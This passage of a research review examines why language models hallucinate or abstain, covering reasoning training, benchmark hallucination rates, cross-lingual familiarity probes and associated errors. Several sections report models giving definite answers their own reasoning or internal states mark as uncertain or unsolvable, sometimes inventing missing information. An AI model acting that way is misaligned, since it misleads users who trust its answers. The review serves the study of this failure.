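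AbstentionBench shows that scale does not fix abstention in general. But like the benchmarks in that study, it has no category for unfamiliar names, so it does not directly test whether larger models make better use of familiarity.

### Reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the instruction-tuned models from which developers had made them. Abstention fell by 24% on average after reasoning training, although the extra steps might have been expected to reveal gaps in the models' knowledge. Abstention also fell on maths and science questions, where such training improves accuracy most.

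Raising the reasoning limit for one of the models from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate, but its abstention did not improve on one set of maths problems with missing information and got worse on another. Its written reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but the final answer was still definite, sometimes after the model had invented the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, whose internal states indicated that a problem was unsolvable even when their output did not.

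Abstention seems to depend on the stage of training. In checkpoints from the open Tülu 3 project, Kirichenko and colleagues found that finetuning on examples and on human preferences generally improved abstention, but reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then reduced it. They suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers teaches models to give a definite answer even when the question has none, which would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring.

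Research from 2026 extends the result to newer models and other settings:

- *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their instruction-tuned versions. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered, and they wrote long chains of reasoning on questions they should have declined. As the title indicates, changing the reward can reverse some of this.
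- *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction for a robot. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, size had little effect on abstention, and higher reasoning effort lowered it. Six frontier models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object in the instruction was missing, but in only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, with no significant increase in unnecessary abstentions. The low abstention rates therefore at least partly reflect the models' default behaviour rather than the limit of their ability.

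### Error rates in current frontier models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is more relevant to factual recall. It has 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, for example which county contained the farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case. Models answer without search tools and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

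The benchmark's hallucination rate leaves out every question the model answers correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis published the percentage of questions that models answered wrongly, out of those they did not get right. The rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort. In November, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Astra's wrong answers are a smaller share of all the questions, because the rate excludes those it got right.

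The difference can be large. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also lists a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the hallucination rate, this gives the share of correct answers:

correct = (net score/100 + hallucination rate) / (1 + hallucination rate)

Carbon answers about 59% of the full set correctly, from (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, and about 5% incorrectly. Opus 5.5 answers about 65% correctly, from (0.48 + 0.50)/1.50, and about 17% incorrectly. Opus 5.5 can answer more of the questions, but it guesses much more often on those it can't answer.

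The hallucination rate can rise while errors become rarer, because its denominator counts only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and that number shrinks as the model learns more. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 40/80, or 50%. If a larger version gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 10, its rate is 20/30, or 67%, although it makes half as many false statements. The questions that the larger model doesn't answer correctly are also likely to be harder.

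Developers of most frontier models do not publish parameter counts, so these rates reveal little about scale. Among models with published weights, Jackson and colleagues found in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. In the same tests, Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, while Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and had a rate of 48%. Haiku therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, and Opus to about 31%.

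The rate can also change quickly between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. (GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is not directly comparable, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy in October.)

These figures don't show why a model abstains, or whether it recognised the subject of a question it got wrong. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% could reflect a familiarity signal that reliably triggers abstention, a check during its written reasoning, or training that makes it cautious about difficult questions in general. To connect the rates to the entity-recognition explanation, researchers would have to sort the questions by how familiar each model is with their subjects and then examine its activations, which outsiders cannot do with these models.

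### Evidence from inside larger models

Most evidence from inside larger open models concerns signals other than known-entity features. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on the activity of the components behind the decision to answer, and it improved that decision in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters as well as in smaller ones. Brzezinka reports that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) used probes on the question alone to predict whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer correctly. The closest evidence on known-entity features comes from Vicentino, who found a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown entities, but amplifying it did not improve abstention. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found that steering had a weaker effect in Gemma 2 9B than in the 2B model.

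Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it is unclear which of these models are larger. None of the four experiments traced a path from known-entity features to can't-answer features, so they don't show whether abstention in a frontier model depends on familiarity, as it appears to in Haiku, or on something else.

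## Does the familiarity signal carry over to other languages and scripts?

Familiarity probes usually keep working when the question around a name changes from Polish to English, though less reliably in Gemma-4 than in Bielik. How closely the signal follows an entity's popularity seems to depend on the language of the model's training text. The script of a name also matters, but the best evidence comes from asking models whether two names belong to the same person, which doesn't test abstention. Many experiments change several of these factors at once. For example, translating a question from English into Hindi usually changes both the language and the script of the name.

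### Changing the language of the question

Brzezinka changed the question from the Polish "Kim jest X?" to the English "Who is X?" and left the names unchanged. The test covered four Bielik and two Gemma-4 models and used the famous, obscure and invented entities from the earlier Bielik study. Probes trained on one language and tested on the other kept 96 to 101% of their AUROC when separating famous from invented entities, and 92 to 100% when separating famous from obscure real ones.

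These probes were tested on names they had been trained on in the other language, so they may have partly memorised them. When Brzezinka trained and tested on different entities, the Bielik probes kept 98 to 100% of their AUROC, but the Gemma-4 probes kept only 74 to 93%. These percentages understate the loss because chance is 0.5. For example, if a probe scores 0.90 in the language it was trained on, keeping 74% leaves it at 0.67, and its advantage over chance falls from 0.40 to 0.17.

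Asking the questions in English did not strengthen Gemma-4's familiarity signal. Probes trained and tested in English scored slightly lower than those trained and tested in Polish, by 0.001 to 0.034. Brzezinka concludes that Gemma-4 is limited by its knowledge of these Polish entities, not by difficulty with Polish questions.

The name is the most informative part of these prompts, and it never changed. The experiment therefore shows that the signal persists when the words around a name change, but not that it would be equally strong for "Warsaw" and "Warszawa". The experiment also used only one wording in each language.

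Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, translated whole questions into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao. Each question with a true premise, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?", was paired with one with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" A probe predicted from the last token of each question whether its premise was true. Probes transferred best between languages in the middle layers of Llama models and in somewhat later layers of Qwen models. A probe trained on English at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer for transfer, was 89% accurate on English questions and 79% accurate on Khmer ones. Probes trained on Khmer lost less accuracy on other languages.

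Xiao and colleagues then tried to improve transfer by adjusting the activations, without retraining the model or the probe. The simpler method, mean shifting, moves every activation by the average difference between the two languages:

x′ = x + (μ_probe − μ_new)

Here *x* is the activation for a question in the new language, μ_new is the average activation for that language, and μ_probe is the average for the language the probe was trained on. If the probe was trained on English and Khmer activations average 3 lower along some dimension, the method adds 3 to that dimension for every Khmer question. In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, the adjustment raised accuracy in layer 5 from 66% to 79%. By layer 18 it added less than a percentage point, because the unadjusted probes already reached 86%.

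The second method, linear projection, finds the matrix *W* that best converts activations in the new language into those for the same questions in the probe's language. It minimises the squared error:

‖X_probe − X_new W‖²

Each row of the two *X* matrices holds the activations for one question. The fitted matrix can rotate and stretch the activations as well as shift them, and with it, probes transferred to another language did nearly as well as probes tested on their own. A few hundred translated questions were enough to fit it. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best result for Khmer, 88%, came from converting Khmer activations into Malay ones and applying the Malay probe. The information is therefore present in all these languages, in forms that a fairly simple transformation can align.

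But this is information about false premises rather than unfamiliar names. Both ChatGPT questions mention only famous names, so a familiarity signal would not tell them apart. Xiao and colleagues also built a dataset about real and nonexistent entities in English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B classified its questions with 93 to 97% accuracy within each language, and a plot showed real and nonexistent entities separating along one axis in all five. But they fitted that axis to all the languages together, so the plot does not show that a probe trained on one language works in another. The probes may also have partly detected the style of the questions, because GPT-4o wrote most of the unanswerable test questions while the answerable ones came from existing collections.

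Detectors that predict errors in a model's answers have had mixed results across languages. *CrossHallu* (2026) reports that detectors could transfer between English and Arabic in some of the six models tested, including Phi4-mini and Ministral. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), detectors trained on English did worse on German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but training on all five languages together largely restored their performance. German uses the same script as English, so script cannot be the whole reason for the drop.

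### Changing the language of the training text

A graded familiarity signal should be stronger for entities that a model has read more about. Brzezinka tested this in the twelve-model study by calculating Spearman's rank correlation between familiarity scores and page views on Polish Wikipedia. The correlation is 1 if the two orderings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The figures below cover only real entities and are averages over athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

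| Family | Model sizes | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 1.5B, 4.5B, 7B, 11B | 0.35, 0.43, 0.44, 0.57 |
| PLLuM | 4B, 8B, 12B | 0.29, 0.36, 0.28 |
| Gemma-4 | E4B, 12B | 0.09, 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B, 4B, 14B | 0.08, −0.01, 0.11 |

Every model adapted to Polish has a higher correlation than every model that is not. Size matters much less, since the smallest Bielik model has a much higher correlation than Qwen3-14B. If the labels "Polish" and "not Polish" were shuffled among the twelve models, only one of the 792 arrangements would give a gap this large, so the p-value is 0.0013. But models in the same family share training data and methods, and Brzezinka acknowledges that the effective sample is closer to four families than twelve models. There are six ways to choose two families out of four, so a test on families could not give a p-value below about 0.17.

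The two larger PLLuM models provide better evidence, because Brzezinka could compare them with the models they were built from:

| Original model | Correlation before Polish training | PLLuM version | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | PLLuM-8B | 0.36 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.10 | PLLuM-12B | 0.28 |

Architecture, tokeniser and size stayed the same, so they cannot explain the increase. Brzezinka attributes it to continued pretraining on Polish text. The PLLuM models also went through their own instruction tuning, which may have contributed.

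A model may have information about popularity even when the correlation is low, because the probe was trained only to separate popular entities from invented ones, not to rank the real ones. Gemma-4's probe may instead rely on something that varies little with popularity, such as whether a name looks plausible in Polish.

The models' answers suggest that Polish training also taught them about the entities. Bielik-11B's share of correct answers rose from 6% for the least viewed tenth of entities to 68% for the most viewed. PLLuM-12B reached 43% for the most viewed tenth and Qwen3-14B only 16%. Fame could have raised both familiarity and accuracy, but in Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B the familiarity score still helped predict errors after Brzezinka accounted for page views and entity type.

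Training a model to use a language does not necessarily teach it about the places where that language is spoken. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba about population and health statistics. They asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, which let them separate a missing fact from difficulty with the language. One of the models, N-ATLaS, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model finetuned on about 200,000 instruction examples in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. It answered 15% of the Nigerian questions correctly in English, 12% in Hausa, 8% in Yoruba and 6% in Igbo. There is no result for the original Llama model, so the finetuning may have helped somewhat, but N-ATLaS still lacked most of the facts.

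The eight models averaged 49 to 50% accuracy in English for the UK and US but 20% for Nigeria. Asking in Yoruba instead of English lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 points for the UK and US, which the models knew more about, and by 9 points for Nigeria. All eight correctly gave the age range of the women interviewed in a 2024 Nigerian health survey when asked in English, but only four did so in Yoruba.

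### Changing the script of the name

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names belonged to the same person. Each of the 601 matching pairs combined a person's usual name with a birth name, pseudonym or other alias. Both names had established spellings in Latin script and in Devanagari, which Marathi and Hindi use. For each person, Gopal and colleagues also made a mismatched pair with someone else, nearly always of the same occupation, such as Lady Gaga and Reese Witherspoon.

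Qwen2.5-7B accepted the following shares of the matching pairs:

| Script of the names | Question in Marathi | Question in English |
|---|---|---|
| Both Devanagari | 8.5% | 28.2% |
| Devanagari, then Latin | 29.4% | 61.3% |
| Latin, then Devanagari | 35.0% | 66.0% |
| Both Latin | 35.1% | 56.3% |

The model rejected nearly all the mismatched pairs in every condition. Script and question language each made a difference, since the model did much better on the same Devanagari names when the question was in English. With Marathi questions, the larger Mistral-Small model had a similar gap between scripts, accepting 14% of the matching pairs in Devanagari and 40% in Latin. Gemma 2 2B accepted 92% of the matching Devanagari pairs, but it also accepted 75% of the mismatched ones.

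Gopal and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with 374 of the same people in Malayalam, a language from a different family with its own script. With Malayalam questions, the model accepted 5.3% of matching pairs in Malayalam script and 48.8% in Latin script. With Marathi questions about the same people, it accepted 10.4% in Devanagari and 41.0% in Latin script. Software produced most of the Malayalam spellings and a speaker then checked them, so some may be less common than the Devanagari ones.

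#### Tokens or familiar spellings?

One possible cause is that Qwen splits Devanagari names into 16.5 tokens on average, compared with 5.7 for their Latin spellings. To test this, Gopal and colleagues converted the Devanagari names into Latin letters with five automatic schemes, which cut the average to between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens. The conversions did not reliably improve performance, but the established Latin spellings fully restored it.

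The automatic versions often looked odd. George Eliot became "jorja iliyata" and Indira Gandhi became "imdira gamdhi". This suggests that the model benefits from a spelling it has seen before, and that Latin letters alone are not enough. Names that took the most tokens in Devanagari relative to Latin gained somewhat more from the change of script, so token count still had a small effect. Gopal and colleagues did not test correct but unusual Latin spellings, which would help separate the effect of a spelling's accuracy from that of its familiarity.

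#### A threshold in the wrong place

Most of the failure in Devanagari came from the threshold at which Qwen switched from "no" to "yes". Gopal and colleagues calculated the margin, which is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If matching pairs usually had a margin of −2 and mismatched pairs one of −6, Qwen would say "no" to both, although a threshold of −4 would separate them.

On 120 held-out people with Marathi questions, adding a constant to the margin raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on matching and mismatched pairs) from 0.525 to 0.879. A probe trained only on Latin names scored 0.933 on Devanagari names, so the constant closed 87% of the gap between the model's score and the probe's. In the Malayalam test, the model accepted only 5.3% of matching pairs, but its margins ranked them above mismatched pairs with an AUROC of 0.925. The AUROC for Latin names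 was 0.990, so changing the script also made the model somewhat worse at telling the pairs apart.

The probe's score is less impressive given that a classifier that compared only the strings also scored 0.933. When Gopal and colleagues chose mismatched names that looked more alike, the string classifier's score fell to 0.796 and the probe's to 0.908. The activations therefore contained information beyond simple spelling overlap, although the probe may have used subtler spelling patterns rather than knowledge about the person.

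Gopal and colleagues also used activation patching to find where in the model a change of script affects the answer. They copied parts of the residual stream from a run on the names in Latin script into a run on the names in Devanagari. Patching had the most effect at the second name, mainly in the middle layers. Replacing the activations at both names and the question mark in layers 12 to 17 corrected half of the answers to Marathi questions, 60% for Hindi and 71% for English, without making the model accept any mismatched pairs. The samples were small, with 12 people for Marathi, 15 for Hindi and 24 for English.

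As a control, Gopal and colleagues inserted activations from the wrong person's names at the second name. The correct person's activations helped clearly more than the wrong person's in Marathi, but there was no clear difference in Hindi or English, so part of the benefit may come from a general effect of Latin-script activations. With Marathi questions, adding one fixed vector to every Devanagari pair raised acceptance of matching pairs from 6.5% to 33.5%. Adding a constant to the margin instead raised it to 31.2%, so the vector probably also worked mainly by making the model generally more likely to say "yes".

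None of this measures abstention or familiarity directly. The prompt supplies both names, and a model could match them by spelling without knowing the person, or recognise both without knowing that they refer to the same person. But the result suggests that if a model declines to answer whenever familiarity falls below a fixed threshold, a small drop for Devanagari names could make it decline questions about people it knows. The threshold would then need adjusting, even if the signal still separated known from unknown names.

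### Do languages share the features for a name?

A familiarity signal can carry over between scripts more easily if the model connects the different spellings of a name to the same information. Qwen does this in its early layers for many names, but far from all. Gopal and colleagues tested this by giving it each Devanagari name alone and looking for the closest match among 601 names in Latin script. In layer 3, the correct name came first for 51% of people's usual names or aliases and 46% of the other group, whereas guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. In layer 8, the match was correct for 41% of names with ten tokens or fewer but only 17% of those with more than 20.

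Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, tested whether models complete an English factual statement the same way when its subject is named in another language. They took statements such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced only the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages, and compared the model's predictions with those for the English original. In Llama 3 models, predictions matched less well when the name was in a non-Latin script, and script mattered more than language family or geography. For languages dissimilar to English, such as Arabic and Tamil, the match was about as poor as when the sentence had no subject. As in the Devanagari experiment, converting names into Latin letters did not help.

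If such a name brings up few associations, the signals that normally mark it as familiar may also be weak. This is an inference, because Ai and colleagues did not look for known-entity features. They also found that a shared script is not essential. A model with a larger vocabulary, and therefore less token overlap between languages, was slightly more consistent than a comparable model with a smaller vocabulary.

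According to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), models represent sentences with the same meaning similarly in their middle layers, but other research has found that writing a non-Latin language in Latin letters activates a largely different set of language-related features. A known-name feature that a sparse autoencoder finds using English names could therefore stay inactive on a Devanagari name even if a different feature registers the name as familiar, so its inactivity would not prove that the model lacks a familiarity signal in that script.

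A small, informal experiment also tested steering in English and Arabic on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. It used 4,697 transcoder features that were active on a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport but not on the same sentence about Michael Batkin. Adding them to the English Batkin sentence at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the most likely next word. In Arabic, adding Jordan's features at normal strength raised the probability of the word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28.0%, but doubling their strength lowered it to 5.2%.

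This may mean that recognition is more fragile in Arabic, but the evidence is weak. The Arabic names for basketball and football both start with "ball", so a higher probability for that word doesn't necessarily mean the model recalled Jordan's sport. Features for the Eiffel Tower did not show the same fragility in Arabic, although they pushed the model towards placing an invented tower in Dubai instead of Paris.

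Removing the chosen features also had no more effect than removing random ones. Removing all 4,697 features from the English Jordan sentence lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by about as much. Removing 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for the invented names had less effect than removing 535 random features. The experiment therefore didn't isolate a recognition circuit in English, let alone show that Arabic has a weaker one. It also used a base model, so it could not test abstention.

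### Does abstention change with the language?

No published experiment seems to have measured how often models abstain when asked about the same entity in two scripts. The closest evidence is *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on questions about news events, in English and in the main language of the country concerned. For 10 of 16 countries, the average difference in accuracy between the two languages was under 3%. Qwen2-72B lost the most accuracy outside English, largely because it declined to answer more often.

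The event was the same in both versions, so the extra abstentions cannot be due to more obscure events. But the translations changed the language of the question, the form of many names and, for countries such as India and Russia, the script. The names may have become less familiar to the model, or the model may have been more reluctant to answer in those languages in general. In Amharic and in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea, accuracy fell sharply for every model. Tok Pisin uses the Latin alphabet, so accuracy can fall sharply without a change of script.

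Language can affect abstention even when no unfamiliar name is involved. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. When told that a problem might be unsolvable, French-Alpaca-8B abstained most in French and Llama-Krikri-8B, a model adapted to Greek, abstained most in Greek. Each model also declined solvable problems more often in that language. Language adaptation seems to have made them more likely to abstain rather than better at choosing when to.

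Other models tend to answer anyway. In the multilingual tasks in *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), which included translation and writing code, incorrect output was far more common than explicit refusal. Xiao and colleagues found a similar problem with questions based on false premises, which Qwen2.5-7B handled correctly 31% of the time in English, 8% in Khmer and under 1% in Lao. A hint that the premise might be false raised the score to only 12% in Khmer and 2% in Lao. In Vietnamese it raised the score from 20% to 44%, so the model evidently had not been making full use of what it knew in that language.

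Afolabi and colleagues' results suggest why such answers could be a particular risk in languages with little training text. A model may recognise a subject in Yoruba but fail to retrieve a fact about it that it can give in English. If the familiarity signal carried over to Yoruba but the fact did not, the Haiku account would predict a hallucination. The *NaijaFacts* scores cannot be used to test this prediction, because they count abstentions as wrong answers and the models were told to reply with only the answer.

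Serbian would suit a direct test, because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters and a model's training data probably includes famous names in both. Researchers could keep the question in one script, change only the script of the name, and use a model that sometimes abstains, such as Gemma-4-12B. They would measure the familiarity signal, abstention and accuracy for famous, obscure and invented people. If abstention rose while the signal stayed the same, the change of script would be affecting the decision in some other way. If the signal fell for the same famous people on whom the model began to abstain, restoring the signal to its level in the other script should make the model answer again.

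## Can the explanation cover false claims about well-known entities?

The explanation only partly covers these errors. If a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, its familiarity with Obama may explain why it answers at all, but not why it picks Chicago over Honolulu. The model may also know the right city, but claim 4 says that hallucinations arise when the fact is missing.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago to illustrate associated hallucinations, which are false answers that a model produces from strong learned associations with the subject. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in training text. This association can help a model say where Obama taught law, but it can also lead the model to give the wrong birthplace. An unassociated hallucination draws little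 on what the model has learned about the subject, as when a model names Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a person it has learned nothing about.

### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues gave the base versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 12,293 statements about people to complete. Each statement asked for a father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so Obama's birthplace illustrates the idea but is not in the data. They sorted the answers in three steps:

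1. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the one in Wikidata.
2. For each wrong answer, they ran the model again with attention to the subject's tokens blocked and measured how far its output probabilities shifted.
3. They called the error associated if the shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

Attention is the only route by which information about the subject can reach later tokens, so a large shift means that the prediction depended on the subject. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

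JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

*P* and *Q* are the output probabilities before and after blocking, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In bits, JS ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With only two possible tokens, JS is 0.40 if blocking lowers the probability of the model's answer from 80% to 10%, but 0.007 if blocking lowers it from 10% to 5%.

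| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. Because the threshold is an average, many correct answers fall below it too. An "unassociated" error therefore depends less on the subject than a typical correct answer does, but may still depend on it.

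Cheang and colleagues also split the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular subjects, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, 52% were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Associated errors thus occurred mainly with popular subjects, but even there, unassociated errors were more than twice as common.

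Some of those unassociated errors may be the clearest cases of claim 4, in which the person is famous but the model never learned a particular fact, such as the mother's name. But neither model had conversational finetuning, so both completed the statements. The counts can't show whether a chat model would have abstained on these questions, or whether familiarity with the person would have prevented it from abstaining.

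### The same pathway as correct recall

In LLaMA, associated errors looked much like correct answers at each stage of the recall process that Geva and colleagues had described. The subject's vectors were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in layers 10 to 15. In the middle layers, attention also carried about as much information from the subject to the last token for associated errors as for correct answers, and less for unassociated errors.

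By layer 25, the last-token vectors for different correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 with each other, as did those for associated errors. The average for unassociated errors stayed at about 0.5. Cheang and colleagues explain that when little information from the subject reaches the last token, its vector mostly reflects wording that many prompts share. The results for Mistral were similar.

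Some of this similarity follows from how they sorted the errors. They acknowledge that blocking attention was bound to have a strong effect on associated errors, because they had used that effect to select those errors. They reply that corrupting the subject's vectors or the last token's vector also had a strong effect on associated errors and correct answers, and that they used neither intervention for labelling.

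This reply only partly solves the problem. Blocking attention stops the subject's information from reaching the answer, and corrupting the subject's vectors damages the same information at its source, so an error that is sensitive to one intervention will usually be sensitive to the other. The threshold also favours confident errors, because a token with a probability of 80% can drop further than one with 10%. Confident errors would be hard to distinguish from correct answers by their probability, whatever mechanism produced them. The link with popularity is better evidence, because the labelling did not use page views.

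A model's answer can also depend on the subject's name without drawing on knowledge of the person. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model named the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father as "Salomon Menuhin", apparently an invented person. The surname alone could have suggested much of that answer. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model answered "baseball" three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays. The correct answer is football, and the model may have guessed from the Japanese name. Blocking attention to the subject would hide such clues along with any real knowledge. But obscure people have suggestive names too, and only 1% of LLaMA's answers about the least popular subjects were associated errors, so such guesses probably don't explain most associated errors.

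Studies that sample several answers to the same question give less clear evidence about popularity. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) found that errors about popular entities tended to be confident and the same in every answer, whereas errors about rare entities varied. However, the sample of popular entities was small, and the pattern was clear only for Llama-3-8B. In a test by Darshan and colleagues, popularity predicted whether a model would repeat an error with an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than chance. A repeated error is not necessarily an associated one, but the two results are a reason not to infer that a model is familiar with an entity from the consistency of its answers.

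### Detecting associated errors and training models to abstain

Cheang and colleagues tested several detectors on equal numbers of correct answers and errors. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

| What the detector used | Associated errors vs correct answers | Unassociated errors vs correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
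| Vector at the final token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The detectors work well for unassociated errors, but so do page views, which require no access to the model. Much of what the detectors measure may therefore be the model's familiarity with the person. For associated errors, popularity and answer probability are useless. The best probe does somewhat better than chance, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.72, so the activations contain some information about correctness, as they may in the largest Bielik model. But that signal is too weak to determine reliably when the model should abstain.

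Cheang and colleagues then tried to teach LLaMA-3-8B to abstain, using a method they call refusal tuning. They finetuned one copy on 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors, replacing the answers with a stock abstention, and 1,000 prompts the model had answered correctly, keeping those answers. They finetuned a second copy the same way, but used prompts that had produced associated errors instead of unassociated ones. They tested both copies on 200 new prompts from each group.

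| Errors used for training | Abstention on unassociated errors | Abstention on associated errors | Abstention on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | no figure given |

The first copy abstained on associated errors about as often as on questions the original model had answered correctly. It had learned to recognise unassociated errors, but not to tell associated ones from correct answers. The entity-recognition explanation predicts this result if the finetuning taught the copy to abstain when its information about the subject was weak. The copy would then answer questions about well-known subjects whether or not its answers were right.

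Training directly on associated errors barely helped. The training made only one pass over the data and changed only a small set of added weights, so more training might have raised the 33%. But the same amount of training was enough for unassociated errors, so associated errors seem harder to learn from.

### Knowing an entity and knowing a fact about it

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, found that Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J can fail at either of two stages of recall. In some errors, the MLPs in the lower layers supplied too little information about the subject. In others, attention heads in the upper layers failed to select the right attribute. A familiarity signal at the subject's name could reveal the first kind of failure but not the second, where the signal is present as usual.

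The entity cells that Yona and colleagues found also suggest that a model can represent an entity separately from the fact being asked about. For most of the entities tested, activating a single neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was enough to recover correct facts about the entity, even when the prompt did not mention it. Since the neuron supplied the entity, the wording of the prompt must have determined which fact the model retrieved.

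Ferrando and colleagues count an entity as known when the model gets two of its attributes right. This leaves the same gap, because a model could do that for a player and still not know the player's birthplace. In a separate experiment, they looked for a signal of upcoming errors after the whole question, when the model has read both the name and the relation. In the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model, one feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The feature may reflect whether the model knows the particular fact, but the questions covered both known and unknown entities, so familiarity with the entity could account for some of the score.

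Lu and colleagues give more direct evidence that the relation matters. They asked four chat models about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation. To describe each relation, they took real pairs and fitted one linear map from the subject's vector *s* to the vector *o* of the correct answer:

ô = W s + b

They then tested on new pairs how much closer the predicted vector *ô* was to the correct answer than the subject's own vector had been:

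Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

A high value means that one formula works for the whole relation. The values included 0.94 for a landmark's country, 0.92 for a star's constellation and 0.62 for a company's chief executive. The higher the value, the more often the models answered instead of abstaining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models. For example, a model placed the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius.

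Lu and colleagues suggest that such a formula lets a model produce a plausible answer without knowing anything about the subject. Their evidence is correlational, and models may also be more likely to guess when a relation has few possible answers. But the correlation remained at 0.67 or above in combined analyses that controlled for name length and how much the names looked like those of real entities. The decision to answer therefore seems to depend on what the question asks as well as on whether the name is familiar, which a circuit that responded only to the name could not account for.

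### When the model has the fact

Some errors about familiar entities occur even though the model has learned the answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can give false answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) therefore classifies hallucinations separately by knowledge and by certainty.

Rephrasing the question is one way to tell whether a model has the fact. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes confident errors that at least one rewording corrects from those that persist in every wording. If a rewording corrects the error, the model can evidently retrieve the fact. Persistent errors are better candidates for claim 4, although a strong false association could also survive every rewording. The persistent errors were the hardest to correct, even when the model received outside information.

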